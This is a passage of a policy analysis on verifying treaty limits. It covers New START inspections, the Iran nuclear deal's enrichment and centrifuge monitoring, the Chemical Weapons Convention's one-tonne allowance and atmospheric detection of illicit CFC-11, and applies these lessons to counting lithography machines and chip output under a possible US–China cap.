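Verification began with a data exchange. Every six months, each side updated a shared database with the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Between updates, it notified the other side of changes, such as moving a missile to another base or scrapping one. Each side had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, so the other had time to watch the gate by satellite.

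START I required unique identifiers only for mobile missiles. They worked so well that New START required one for every missile and heavy bomber, usually its serial number. An inspector at a base could compare the numbers she read with those in the database, and would find a discrepancy if a missile's number was listed at another base or not listed at all.

However, the owner supplied the numbers, and Woolf records the objection that the United States could not be sure each was unique. They were more like the painted numbers on Fetter and Garwin's tanks than a tag that nobody can copy. Still, an owner who used one number twice would have had to keep every notification about both items consistent for years. Identifiers can also be hard to reach on a missile already in its silo or submarine tube.

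Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight, Type Two, were for places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, and for sites that a side said it had closed. START I had allowed 28 comparable inspections, but by 2010 Russia had 34 sites instead of 60, so 18 inspections gave slightly better coverage.

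Exhibitions took place separately, at the owner's invitation. A side used them to show the features of a new type of weapon or to prove that it had converted an old one so that it no longer counted. By early 2014 the United States had exhibited a B-1B bomber converted to conventional weapons and a submarine converted to carry cruise missiles, and Russia had exhibited its new RS-24 missile. Under a cap, the definition of what counts matters as much as the number, and a government has an incentive to reclassify items on paper so that they no longer count.

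The State Department's final count was 328 inspections by the two sides together and more than 25,000 notifications. The last figures that both sides exchanged were for September 2022:

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, in use or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

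Russia was one warhead below its limit, and the United States was exactly at one of its limits. These totals came from the states' own declarations, and inspectors only tested whether the entries were true. If inspectors had instead estimated the totals by measurement, a state so close to a limit would have run a high risk of being falsely accused.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

The warhead limit was the hardest to check. On a Type One inspection, the team arrived in the country and then named the base it wanted to see. The host had to stop moving missiles in or out. At the base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and they picked one missile. The host then exposed the missile's front end, with a separate cover over each warhead to hide its design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. If they suspected an object the host called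 non-nuclear was a warhead, they could check it with a neutron detector.

START I used a simpler counting rule than New START. It attributed a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a type, based mainly on flight tests, and inspectors checked only that a missile carried no more than that number. One hundred missiles with four attributed warheads each counted as 400, even if some carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually on board, so the same missiles might count as 100 if each carried one.

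In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) considered this change a serious mistake. Smith had analysed the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee in 2010 and objected that ten inspections a year covered only 2 or 3 per cent of the missiles. Whether inspectors found more warheads on one missile than Russia had declared, or found that every missile they inspected matched its declaration, they could not conclude from this whether the whole force exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads.

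An overloaded missile shows that one entry is false, which violates a different rule from the cap. In random sampling, however, the number of missiles inspected matters far more than their share of the force. If one missile in ten had an extra warhead, ten random picks a year would find at least one in the first year with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. If one in twenty did, the probability would be 0.40 in one year and 0.92 over five. The real chances were somewhat lower, because inspectors chose a base first and used some of their visits on bombers. Even so, a state planning to overload its missiles on any significant scale would have expected to be caught within a few years.

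Smith suggested that the United States treat any mismatch between a declaration and an inspection as a violation of the warhead limit itself. This would give inspectors a baseline of zero allowed mismatches, even under a cap that permits some warheads, but it would also turn a clerical error into a treaty crisis.

Smith's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if inspections worked perfectly, both sides could exceed the cap quickly once they abandoned the treaty. Many missiles on both sides carried fewer warheads than they could, and the spare warheads were in storage. Smith cites an estimate that by loading the spares, Russia could increase the number of warheads on its missiles by about a third, and the United States by even more. Preparing to load them did not violate the treaty, and Smith reports that US intelligence agencies thought such preparation was more likely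 than cheating.

### Is elimination easier to verify than limitation?

Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) in April 2026, suggest that the complete elimination of a weapon may be easier to verify than a limit on it, because national security restrictions would be less severe. A state has little reason to protect the secrets of a missile it is about to destroy, but it has to hide the design, and often the location, of one it is keeping. Thielmann notes that the survival of mobile missiles in a war depends on the other side not knowing where they are. Verification must therefore let the other side count these missiles without being able to track them.

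The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and the 1991 START I treaty, which limited them, mostly support the view that a ban is easier to verify than a limit. START I needed twelve types of inspection and rules for almost every movement of a mobile missile, whereas much of the INF inspectors' work was over once the missiles had been destroyed. Smith, who disagreed with New START's supporters about nearly everything else, also thought that a ban on mobile missiles would be easier to verify than a limit.

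At Votkinsk, the ban on one missile led to X-rays of another that was still in service. Elimination reduces the need for secrecy only if the state gives up everything that could be mistaken for the banned item. The US and China would both keep lithography machines, so under a ban on EUV alone, inspectors would have to tell banned machines from permitted ones.

The end of the INF Treaty shows that parties can also disagree about whether a weapon is banned. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia later acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres. One missile should have been enough to prove a violation, but the parties could not agree on whether this one belonged to the banned class. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse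 partly on the parties' failure to make full use of the treaty's commission for settling disputes.

Elimination also makes completeness more important, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. After South Africa gave up its weapons, it let the IAEA go anywhere at any time to confirm that none were left. The VCDNP claim therefore holds for secrecy, but a ban may need a wider search than a cap, even if each item is easier to inspect.

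### Declared and undeclared weapons

Mayhew and colleagues also write that arms control verification is mainly meant to check that declared weapons are as declared and within the limits, while non-proliferation verification is also meant to find what a state has not declared. Most of what American and Russian inspectors did fits their description of arms control. The inspectors went to listed bases, read serial numbers and compared them with a database.

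That description is less accurate for the treaties as a whole. START I allowed inspections of "suspect sites", a small set of listed places where a state might have built or kept undeclared missiles. Mayhew and colleagues include such inspections among the standard methods of arms control, and Ifft says inspectors searched for undeclared items under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Ifft also reports that nobody needed START I's challenge inspections, and New START dropped them.

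Satellites were the main means of searching for hidden missiles. Smith describes a division of labour in which monitors at Votkinsk counted declared production, while the search for covert production relied on satellites and other intelligence. If every lawful missile has to be at a listed place, a satellite picture of one anywhere else points to a possible violation, whatever the national total. Inspections also made it risky to bring a hidden missile to a declared base. The IAEA has no spy satellites or intelligence service of its own, so its inspectors have to do more of the searching.

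The treaties could rely so heavily on satellites because they limited large objects. They never limited non-deployed warheads, which are kept in storage. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the negotiators worried mainly about a surprise attack, in which stored warheads would be useless. Warheads are also small enough to hide in an ordinary building, and their design is among the most sensitive information a state has. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts each country's arsenal at more than 5,000 warheads, so New START's limit covered less than a third of each arsenal.

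If a future treaty capped all warheads, inspectors could no longer concentrate on declared items and would need to search bunkers and workshops for undeclared ones. Mayhew and colleagues expect such inspections to be more intrusive than past ones. Much of the contrast between arms control and non-proliferation therefore comes from the choice of what to count. Lithography machines are smaller than missiles and are used indoors, so a cap on them would probably require more searching on the ground than New START did.

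### The end of inspections

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020, when both sides suspended them because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, but in August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. Russia was by then at war in Ukraine, and that November Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how on-site inspections could take place during a conventional conflict. In January 2023, the State Department declared Russia in violation for refusing inspections and a meeting of the treaty's commission.

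President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. Russia ended its data exchanges and most notifications but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States withheld its own data in response. For the last three years of New START, both sides claimed to respect the cap, but neither could inspect the other's weapons.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but the United States did not accept because it wanted freedom of action while China's arsenal was growing. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a Russian envoy blamed American readiness to use its capacity for breakout. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake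 deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was one, it did not last. By October, Kommersant could find no treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations on limits between the two countries.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration gave no dates or mechanisms, according to Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026). The United States wants China in any new agreement. China, which has a little over 600 warheads by Kang's figures, says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China would have to accept a cap on chipmaking, but it has never accepted one on its nuclear forces.

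### What each side can still see

Without inspections, the two sides are in roughly the same position as under SALT. Satellites can count silos, missile submarines and bombers, and watch missile factories and storage sites. Mobile missiles are harder to monitor because a satellite passes over only from time to time. Each side also has years of inspection records, which Woolf expected to remain useful as long as the same weapons stayed in service. Those records will gradually become obsolete as new types of weapons enter service.

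A satellite cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. If one side sees 100 missiles of a type that can carry four warheads each, it knows only that they carry between 100 and 400 in total. Under START I's rule, those missiles would have counted as 400 warheads, and satellites and flight tests alone could have verified most of the total. New START's rule was fairer to a state that left its missiles partly empty, but it depended on on-site inspections.

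The State Department's January 2025 report to Congress found no large-scale activity above the limits, but said that Russia had probably been close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. American intelligence could still have detected a major build-up, but could not tell whether Russia was just above or just below the cap.

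## The record of limits on otherwise lawful production

A cap on chipmaking would have to limit either production or the machines used for it. New START did neither, since it limited the missiles each side had in service and left factories free to make more. Three other agreements have tried something similar to a chip cap. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) limited how far Iran could enrich uranium and how many centrifuges it could use. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemical agents. The Montreal Protocol cut production of ozone-destroying gases in steps until almost none was lawful.

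### What Iran agreed to limit

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had already renounced nuclear weapons and admitted IAEA inspectors. Like Brazil, it had no ceiling on enrichment. In July 2015 it accepted several ceilings in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, which lifted sanctions in return. The main ones are in *Annex I*, which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes. The ceilings took effect on 16 January 2016.

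| What the deal limited | Limit | Years | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the IR-1 model | 10 | Counting, with daily access on request |
| Centrifuges at Fordow, without uranium | 1,044 IR-1s | 15 | Daily access on request |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 | Online monitor and samples |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 | Weighing and sampling |
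| Heavy water | About 130 tonnes, later 90 | 15 | Visits and measurement of the stock |

Heavy water contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. Reactors that use it can run on natural uranium, and their spent fuel can be a good source of plutonium.

The stock limit was well below what a bomb requires. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), 300 kilograms of the gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, that includes about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. American officials estimated that all the limits together would keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. With that much margin, an excess of a few kilograms would do little harm.

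The enrichment limit worked much like a ban, because one reliable reading of 5 per cent would show a violation. The deal also made Natanz the only place where Iran could enrich and barred nuclear material from Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Years of enrichment had already left some uranium at Fordow, so finding it there would not by itself have shown a violation. The annex therefore required the IAEA to establish how much old uranium remained. Inspectors had to keep running totals for centrifuges, the uranium stock and heavy water.

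### The enrichment monitor

Laboratory results from the usual samples can take weeks, so the deal let the IAEA use an online enrichment monitor, which takes readings continuously from the gas in a pipe. A detector beside the pipe counts gamma rays of an energy characteristic of uranium-235. A higher count could mean richer gas or just more gas, so other sensors record the pressure and temperature, which show how much gas is there. The instrument then calculates

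enrichment = *K* × (*R* − *B*) × *T* / *P*

where *R* is the count rate, *B* is the part of it that comes from uranium stuck to the pipe and from other background, *T* is the temperature, *P* is the pressure, and *K* is a calibration constant. If the pressure and temperature stay the same, a rise in enrichment from 3.67 to 4.5 per cent increases the signal from the gas by 23 per cent.

The monitor would work just as well with a limit of 5 or 20 per cent. But it doesn't measure how much enriched uranium a plant makes in a year, so inspectors still had to weigh cylinders. It also cannot detect gas that the operator sends through a different pipe.

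### Centrifuges in storage

Before the nuclear deal, Iran had more than 16,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It removed about 10,000 IR-1s, its oldest model, and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2ms, and stored them on the site, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. The IAEA monitored the stored centrifuges continuously, and the deal allowed it to use electronic seals. A common type sends light through a loop of optical fibre around the sealed item and records the time of any break in the loop. The seals used in Iran could transmit their status to inspectors elsewhere on the site.

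Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a broken one of the same type, after the IAEA had confirmed the breakage. The IAEA reported 48 withdrawals for Natanz in a quarterly report in late 2016. Iran could resume making IR-1 centrifuges only when the spare stock fell to 500, and then no faster than they were breaking. At 48 withdrawals a quarter, a stock of 10,000 would take about 50 years to fall to 500. So in practice Iran had no permitted reason to make a new IR-1, and inspectors who found one could have recognized a violation without knowing the total.

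The stored centrifuges were also a reserve for breakout, much like the spare mobile missiles under START I. About twice as many centrifuges were in storage as were enriching uranium. If Iran had broken the seals, inspectors would have known quickly but could not have stopped it from reinstalling the machines. To slow reinstallation, the deal required Iran to remove pipework, valves and electrical equipment along with the centrifuges.

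### Counting the parts

Seals could account only for centrifuges that Iran had declared, so the deal extended monitoring back to the workshops to check whether Iran was making others. A centrifuge's rotor, the part that spins, is a thin-walled tube. In several models, flexible sections called bellows join shorter tubes into a longer rotor. Both parts are difficult to make because a small imbalance can wreck the machine.

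Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those already in centrifuges, and report every change. Inspectors could count and number these parts. Iran also had to declare the equipment that made them, such as flow-forming machines, which shape metal into tubes, and filament-winding machines, which can make tubes from carbon fibre. The IAEA monitored this equipment continuously. The arrangement was to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on centrifuges at Natanz.

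Inspectors could extend accountancy from uranium to machine parts by keeping a running total of tubes, as START I's inspectors did for mobile missiles. Unlike a count of centrifuges, this total would also set an upper limit on how many centrifuges the country could have, including any in places the inspectors have never visited. If each centrifuge of a certain design needs four tubes, a country with 40,000 tubes can have at most 10,000 centrifuges of that design.

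The upper limit is valid only if the first inventory was complete and there is no secret workshop. A secret workshop may be harder to find than a secret enrichment plant, because making rotors involves no uranium and so leaves no uranium particles. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site, the annex gave it and Iran 14 days to agree on arrangements. A commission of the parties then had 7 days to advise, and Iran had 3 more to comply. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to empty a small building.

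Supporters replied that Iran would have to hide much more than a workshop. Arms Control Association's *Section 3* accepted that no single element of the deal blocked Iran's path to a weapon, but argued that the limits and monitoring together did. The IAEA was also to monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, so a secret programme would have needed its own uranium, rotors and enrichment site. Each of these would have given the IAEA and foreign intelligence services another chance to discover the programme. This reasoning is sound if the monitoring measures fail independently, but a government can stop cooperating with several of them at the same time.

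### Small excesses and open ones

The first limit Iran exceeded was the 130-tonne limit on heavy water. Its stock reached 130.9 tonnes in February 2016, then fell, but inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. The IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with Iran's vice-president on 2 November. On 8 November the stock was 130.1 tonnes. Amano (2016), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to IAEA Board of Governors*, told the Board that Iran had exceeded 130 tonnes for the second time.

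The extra tenth of a tonne was about two days' output at the plant's full capacity of 16 tonnes a year. Iran said it would prepare to send 5 tonnes abroad, then added another 6. Within a week of measuring the excess, the IAEA had verified and sealed all 11 tonnes (IAEA, 2016). A year later the stock was 114.4 tonnes (IAEA, 2017).

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* called the excess an unjustified violation, because Iran had kept producing for two weeks after reaching the cap. The amount was harmless, since the reactor meant to use the heavy water was years from completion, but the episode raised doubts about how seriously Iran took the limit. The deal was also loosely worded. It gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and said that any surplus would be "made available for export", but set no date by which it had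 to leave the country.

An excess of less than 0.1 per cent is smaller than the standard error the IAEA expects in a uranium balance at an enrichment plant. Inspectors could report the excess because Iran declared its heavy water stock and let them measure it. If Iran had secretly stored a tonne elsewhere, inspectors would have measured 129.1 tonnes and found Iran in compliance.

Inspectors also had to decide what to count in the uranium total. Some enriched uranium was in the process lines of a plant at Isfahan that turned it into powder, and discussions about the quantity were still going on in November 2016. The parties later agreed not to count uranium they judged unrecoverable.

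The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one after another and announced that it was doing so. On 1 July inspectors confirmed that the uranium stock, at about 205 kilograms, was above the limit, and a week later they confirmed enrichment above 3.67 per cent. On 16 November Iran told the IAEA that it had more than 130 tonnes of heavy water. Inspectors measured 131.5 tonnes the next day (IAEA, 2019).

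Iran committed these violations openly to press for sanctions relief. They are therefore good evidence that inspectors could accurately measure an excess where they had access, but little evidence that inspectors would have found a hidden one. The IAEA reported no concealed breach of the quantity limits while the deal was fully in force.

### How the IAEA lost count

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its additional protocol and ended most of the deal's extra monitoring. Inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. Some cameras kept recording for more than a year. Iran held the recordings and had agreed to hand them over if the parties restored the deal. In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of the equipment the IAEA had installed for monitoring under the deal, and the IAEA never received the recordings.

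The IAEA (2025) later wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. An example with invented numbers shows why inspectors cannot recover this knowledge by going back and counting. Suppose a country had 20,000 centrifuges in February 2021 and could make 100 a month. By November 2026 it could have made 6,900 more. If inspectors return and find 22,000, the true total could be anything from 22,000 to 26,900. Iran's production records could leave out hidden machines, and the camera recordings would have been the independent check on those records.

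The IAEA could keep track of Iran's enriched uranium for longer because ordinary safeguards continued at the enrichment plants. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them, and samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations. In June 2025 the IAEA could still estimate Iran's total enriched uranium stock at 9,874.9 kilograms, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten significant quantities.

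If Iran shows inspectors that uranium again, they can weigh it and compare the result with the 2025 figure, but they have no comparable recent figure for centrifuges. That gap also makes their accounting of the uranium less reliable, because uncounted centrifuges could be enriching uranium at a secret site.

### Iran in 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", the same wording as in the agreement with Argentina and Brazil. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

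In September 2025 the earlier Security Council resolutions came back into force. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, so the cap on enrichment fell to zero. A single running cascade would now be a violation, but the IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not tell whether Iran had suspended enrichment. It had no access to any of the four declared enrichment plants and did not know the exact location of one of them, at Isfahan. It could only study commercial satellite images, which showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had kept its most highly enriched uranium.

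The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never opened to inspectors. The only inspections that quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's account of the Board's meeting in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

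Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that attacks followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Whether or not the accusation is true, a government that fears attack has a reason to keep the locations of its machines secret, and a cap requires it to disclose them all.

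Iran's case differs from a US–China agreement because only Iran had to accept the limits. The other parties owed it sanctions relief, and it had no right to inspect their centrifuges. When the United States stopped providing that relief, Iran could respond by exceeding the limits and shutting out inspectors without losing access to anyone else's sites. Under a mutual cap, a state that closed its fabs to inspection could expect to lose access to the other side's fabs. The IAEA also began with decades of safeguards experience in Iran, while neither the United States nor China has an equivalent inspectorate for chips.

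### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets its members use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and for developing protection against attack. Schedule 1, one of its three lists of controlled chemicals, contains sarin, VX, mustard gas and others with few peaceful uses. A member may make or hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

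The Convention also specifies where a member can make them. Most of the allowance must come from a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and those larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres in total. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously. A member may have one other plant for protective purposes, limited to 10 kilograms a year. It may also approve other sites to make up to 10 kilograms a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Members need not declare laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those three purposes.

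The 500-litre vessel limit slows production but doesn't keep the plant under the one-tonne ceiling. If a litre of the mixture weighs about a kilogram and a fifth of it becomes product, a 500-litre batch yields about 100 kilograms. The plant would reach the ceiling after ten batches and could keep producing. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore check the declared quantities and may install instruments at the site. A member must also notify the OPCW 30 days before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another member, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country.

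Outside approved facilities the rule is a ban, so an inspector who confirms sarin in an ordinary pesticide factory has evidence of a violation, even if the country's total is far below a tonne. In 2015 diplomats reported that OPCW inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX at a Syrian military research site where Syria had declared none. Similar traces at an approved facility would be very weak evidence of a violation. The exemption for small laboratories makes the ban somewhat harder to apply, because a few grams in a university may be legal.

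The one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals is workable because hardly anyone needs them. In recent years, fewer than thirty Schedule 1 facilities worldwide have been under declaration. The ceiling is also tiny compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents that Russia declared when it joined the Convention. Industry uses Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in much larger quantities, and for these the Convention requires declarations and inspections but sets no production ceiling. Chipmaking is more like the production of these industrial chemicals than the production of nerve agents in a laboratory.

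The Convention is also multilateral. Its 193 members fund one inspectorate, follow common trade rules and can all question a suspicious declaration. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another's territory, although none has yet done so.

### Gases in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to reduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Each government reports its own figures every year, and the treaty has no inspectors who visit factories. It defines the amounts as

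production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used to make other chemicals

consumption = production + imports − exports

Some gases damage the ozone layer more than others, so governments multiply the tonnage of each gas by its ozone-depleting potential before adding them up. CFC-11 has a value of 1 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 80.

The Montreal Protocol first capped developed countries' CFC production at 1986 levels, then required them to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Between those dates, continuing lawful production made illegal trade harder to detect. In the 1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of new CFCs a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled gas, which was still legal to import. Customs officers and prosecutors responded by tracing shipments and checking papers. With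 world production still over 100,000 tonnes a year, atmospheric measurements could not have picked out the smuggled gas.

By 2012 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. The gas was still leaking from old foam and equipment, known as the bank, but scientists expected the leakage to decline slowly. They can estimate total emissions by measuring how much of the gas is in the atmosphere:

emissions = yearly change in the atmospheric stock + stock / lifetime

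CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years. An atmosphere holding about 5.5 million tonnes would therefore lose about 106,000 tonnes a year if nobody released any more. If the stock falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, somebody must have released about 56,000.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a northern source, and measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. They considered changes in atmospheric circulation and faster leakage of CFC-11 from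 existing products, and concluded that new, unreported production was the likely cause.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 concentrations rose above their usual level when the wind came from eastern China, and these rises had grown by 2014. The researchers used models of how air had travelled to the stations to estimate that yearly emissions from eastern China had increased from about 6,400 tonnes in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017. The increase of 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world had no suitable station nearby.

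Air samples could narrow the search to a region but not to a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. After China stepped up enforcement, global emissions fell back to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to a later study by Montzka and colleagues. By then the violation had lasted about six years.

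Without the phase-out, scientists could still have estimated emissions, but they could not have concluded that someone had broken the treaty. Suppose the treaty had instead allowed production of 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. Spray cans release the gas almost at once, while foam holds much of it for decades. If manufacturers had lawfully shifted from foam to sprays, and the share of each year's production that escaped had risen from 40 to 60 per cent, emissions would have risen by 20,000 tonnes. Such a shift could have explained the increase of 13,000 tonnes without any violation. Even with lawful production near zero, the scientists had to separate the new emissions from some 54,000 tonnes a year that were already escaping, mostly from the bank.

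Measuring China's CFC emissions did not require its permission, because the gas drifted to stations in other countries. The evidence went to a treaty body that includes every UN member, and China had to answer to all of them, including other developing countries that had closed their own CFC plants. Under a bilateral cap on chip production, China would have to answer only to its main rival.

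## What can be counted in a chip fab

To limit chipmaking, negotiators could cap the number of lithography machines, machine-hours, exposures, wafers or finished chips, or the total computing power. These quantities follow the order of production, and a conversion factor links each one to the next. Most of these factors differ between fabs and change from year to year, so a cap on one quantity can leave a lot of room for growth in another.

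An exposure here means one pass of one wafer through a lithography machine. Suppose a machine prints 200 wafers an hour and works 80 per cent of the 8,760 hours in a year. It makes

200 × 8,760 × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 million exposures a year

If each wafer needs 20 passes through this type of machine, and other types print its remaining layers, one machine can process about 70,000 wafers. At 60 good chips per wafer, that is about 4.2 million chips.

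Suppose the fab's engineers find a way to print the same chip in 15 passes. The machine can then expose about 93,000 wafers, enough for 5.6 million chips, a third more than before. The fab would still comply with a limit on machines, machine-hours or exposures, but it would exceed a limit of 70,000 wafers.

### Lithography supply in 2026

New machines are few enough to track one by one. ASML sold 121 lithography machines from July to September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Of these, 17 were EUV machines and 45 were immersion DUV machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer. The company planned to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* (2026) reported that ASML also expected to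 ship about 130 immersion machines that year. A register of both types would have grown by about 200 entries in 2026. It would grow faster later, since ASML (2026) expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028.

China has received no EUV machines from ASML. The Netherlands has also restricted some immersion models since 2023, but ASML can still export many others to China, according to Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까* (2026). Some of these can go only to certain firms, for making older kinds of chips. Ball, who was arguing for tighter controls, told a congressional subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that Chinese firms then stockpile these machines or move them to advanced production lines. It is undisputed, though, that Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made with immersion machines.

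The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by barring ASML from delivering immersion machines to the main Chinese chipmakers and from providing maintenance, software updates or spare parts for machines they already have (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, calling its reach beyond US territory unacceptable (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)). The bill has not become law, so ASML can still service machines in China.

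China is also starting to make its own lithography machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, said some critical parts still came from Japan, and found no published figures for speed or accuracy. A Chinese EUV prototype had produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In October a Chinese company displayed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent domestic. ASML's chief executive called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO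 Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026), though he was speaking to investors and was unlikely to tell them otherwise.

### How many machines there are

Outsiders disagree on how many machines China has. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024. A Washington think tank, which Segye Ilbo does not name, estimated that Chinese fabs had acquired 343 immersion machines by early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* quotes a company manager's figure of about 1,400, but that total included metrology machines, which measure wafers instead of printing on them. The figures cover different years and types of equipment, so they may all be roughly right. A treaty would have to specify which types of machine count and whether they count before they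 are unpacked.

ASML knows where it delivered each machine, but governments apparently cannot always check. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asked the company whether an EUV machine, which weighs about 180 tonnes, might have reached China. ASML denied shipping any there, and the Commerce Department did not say whether it had evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* (2026).

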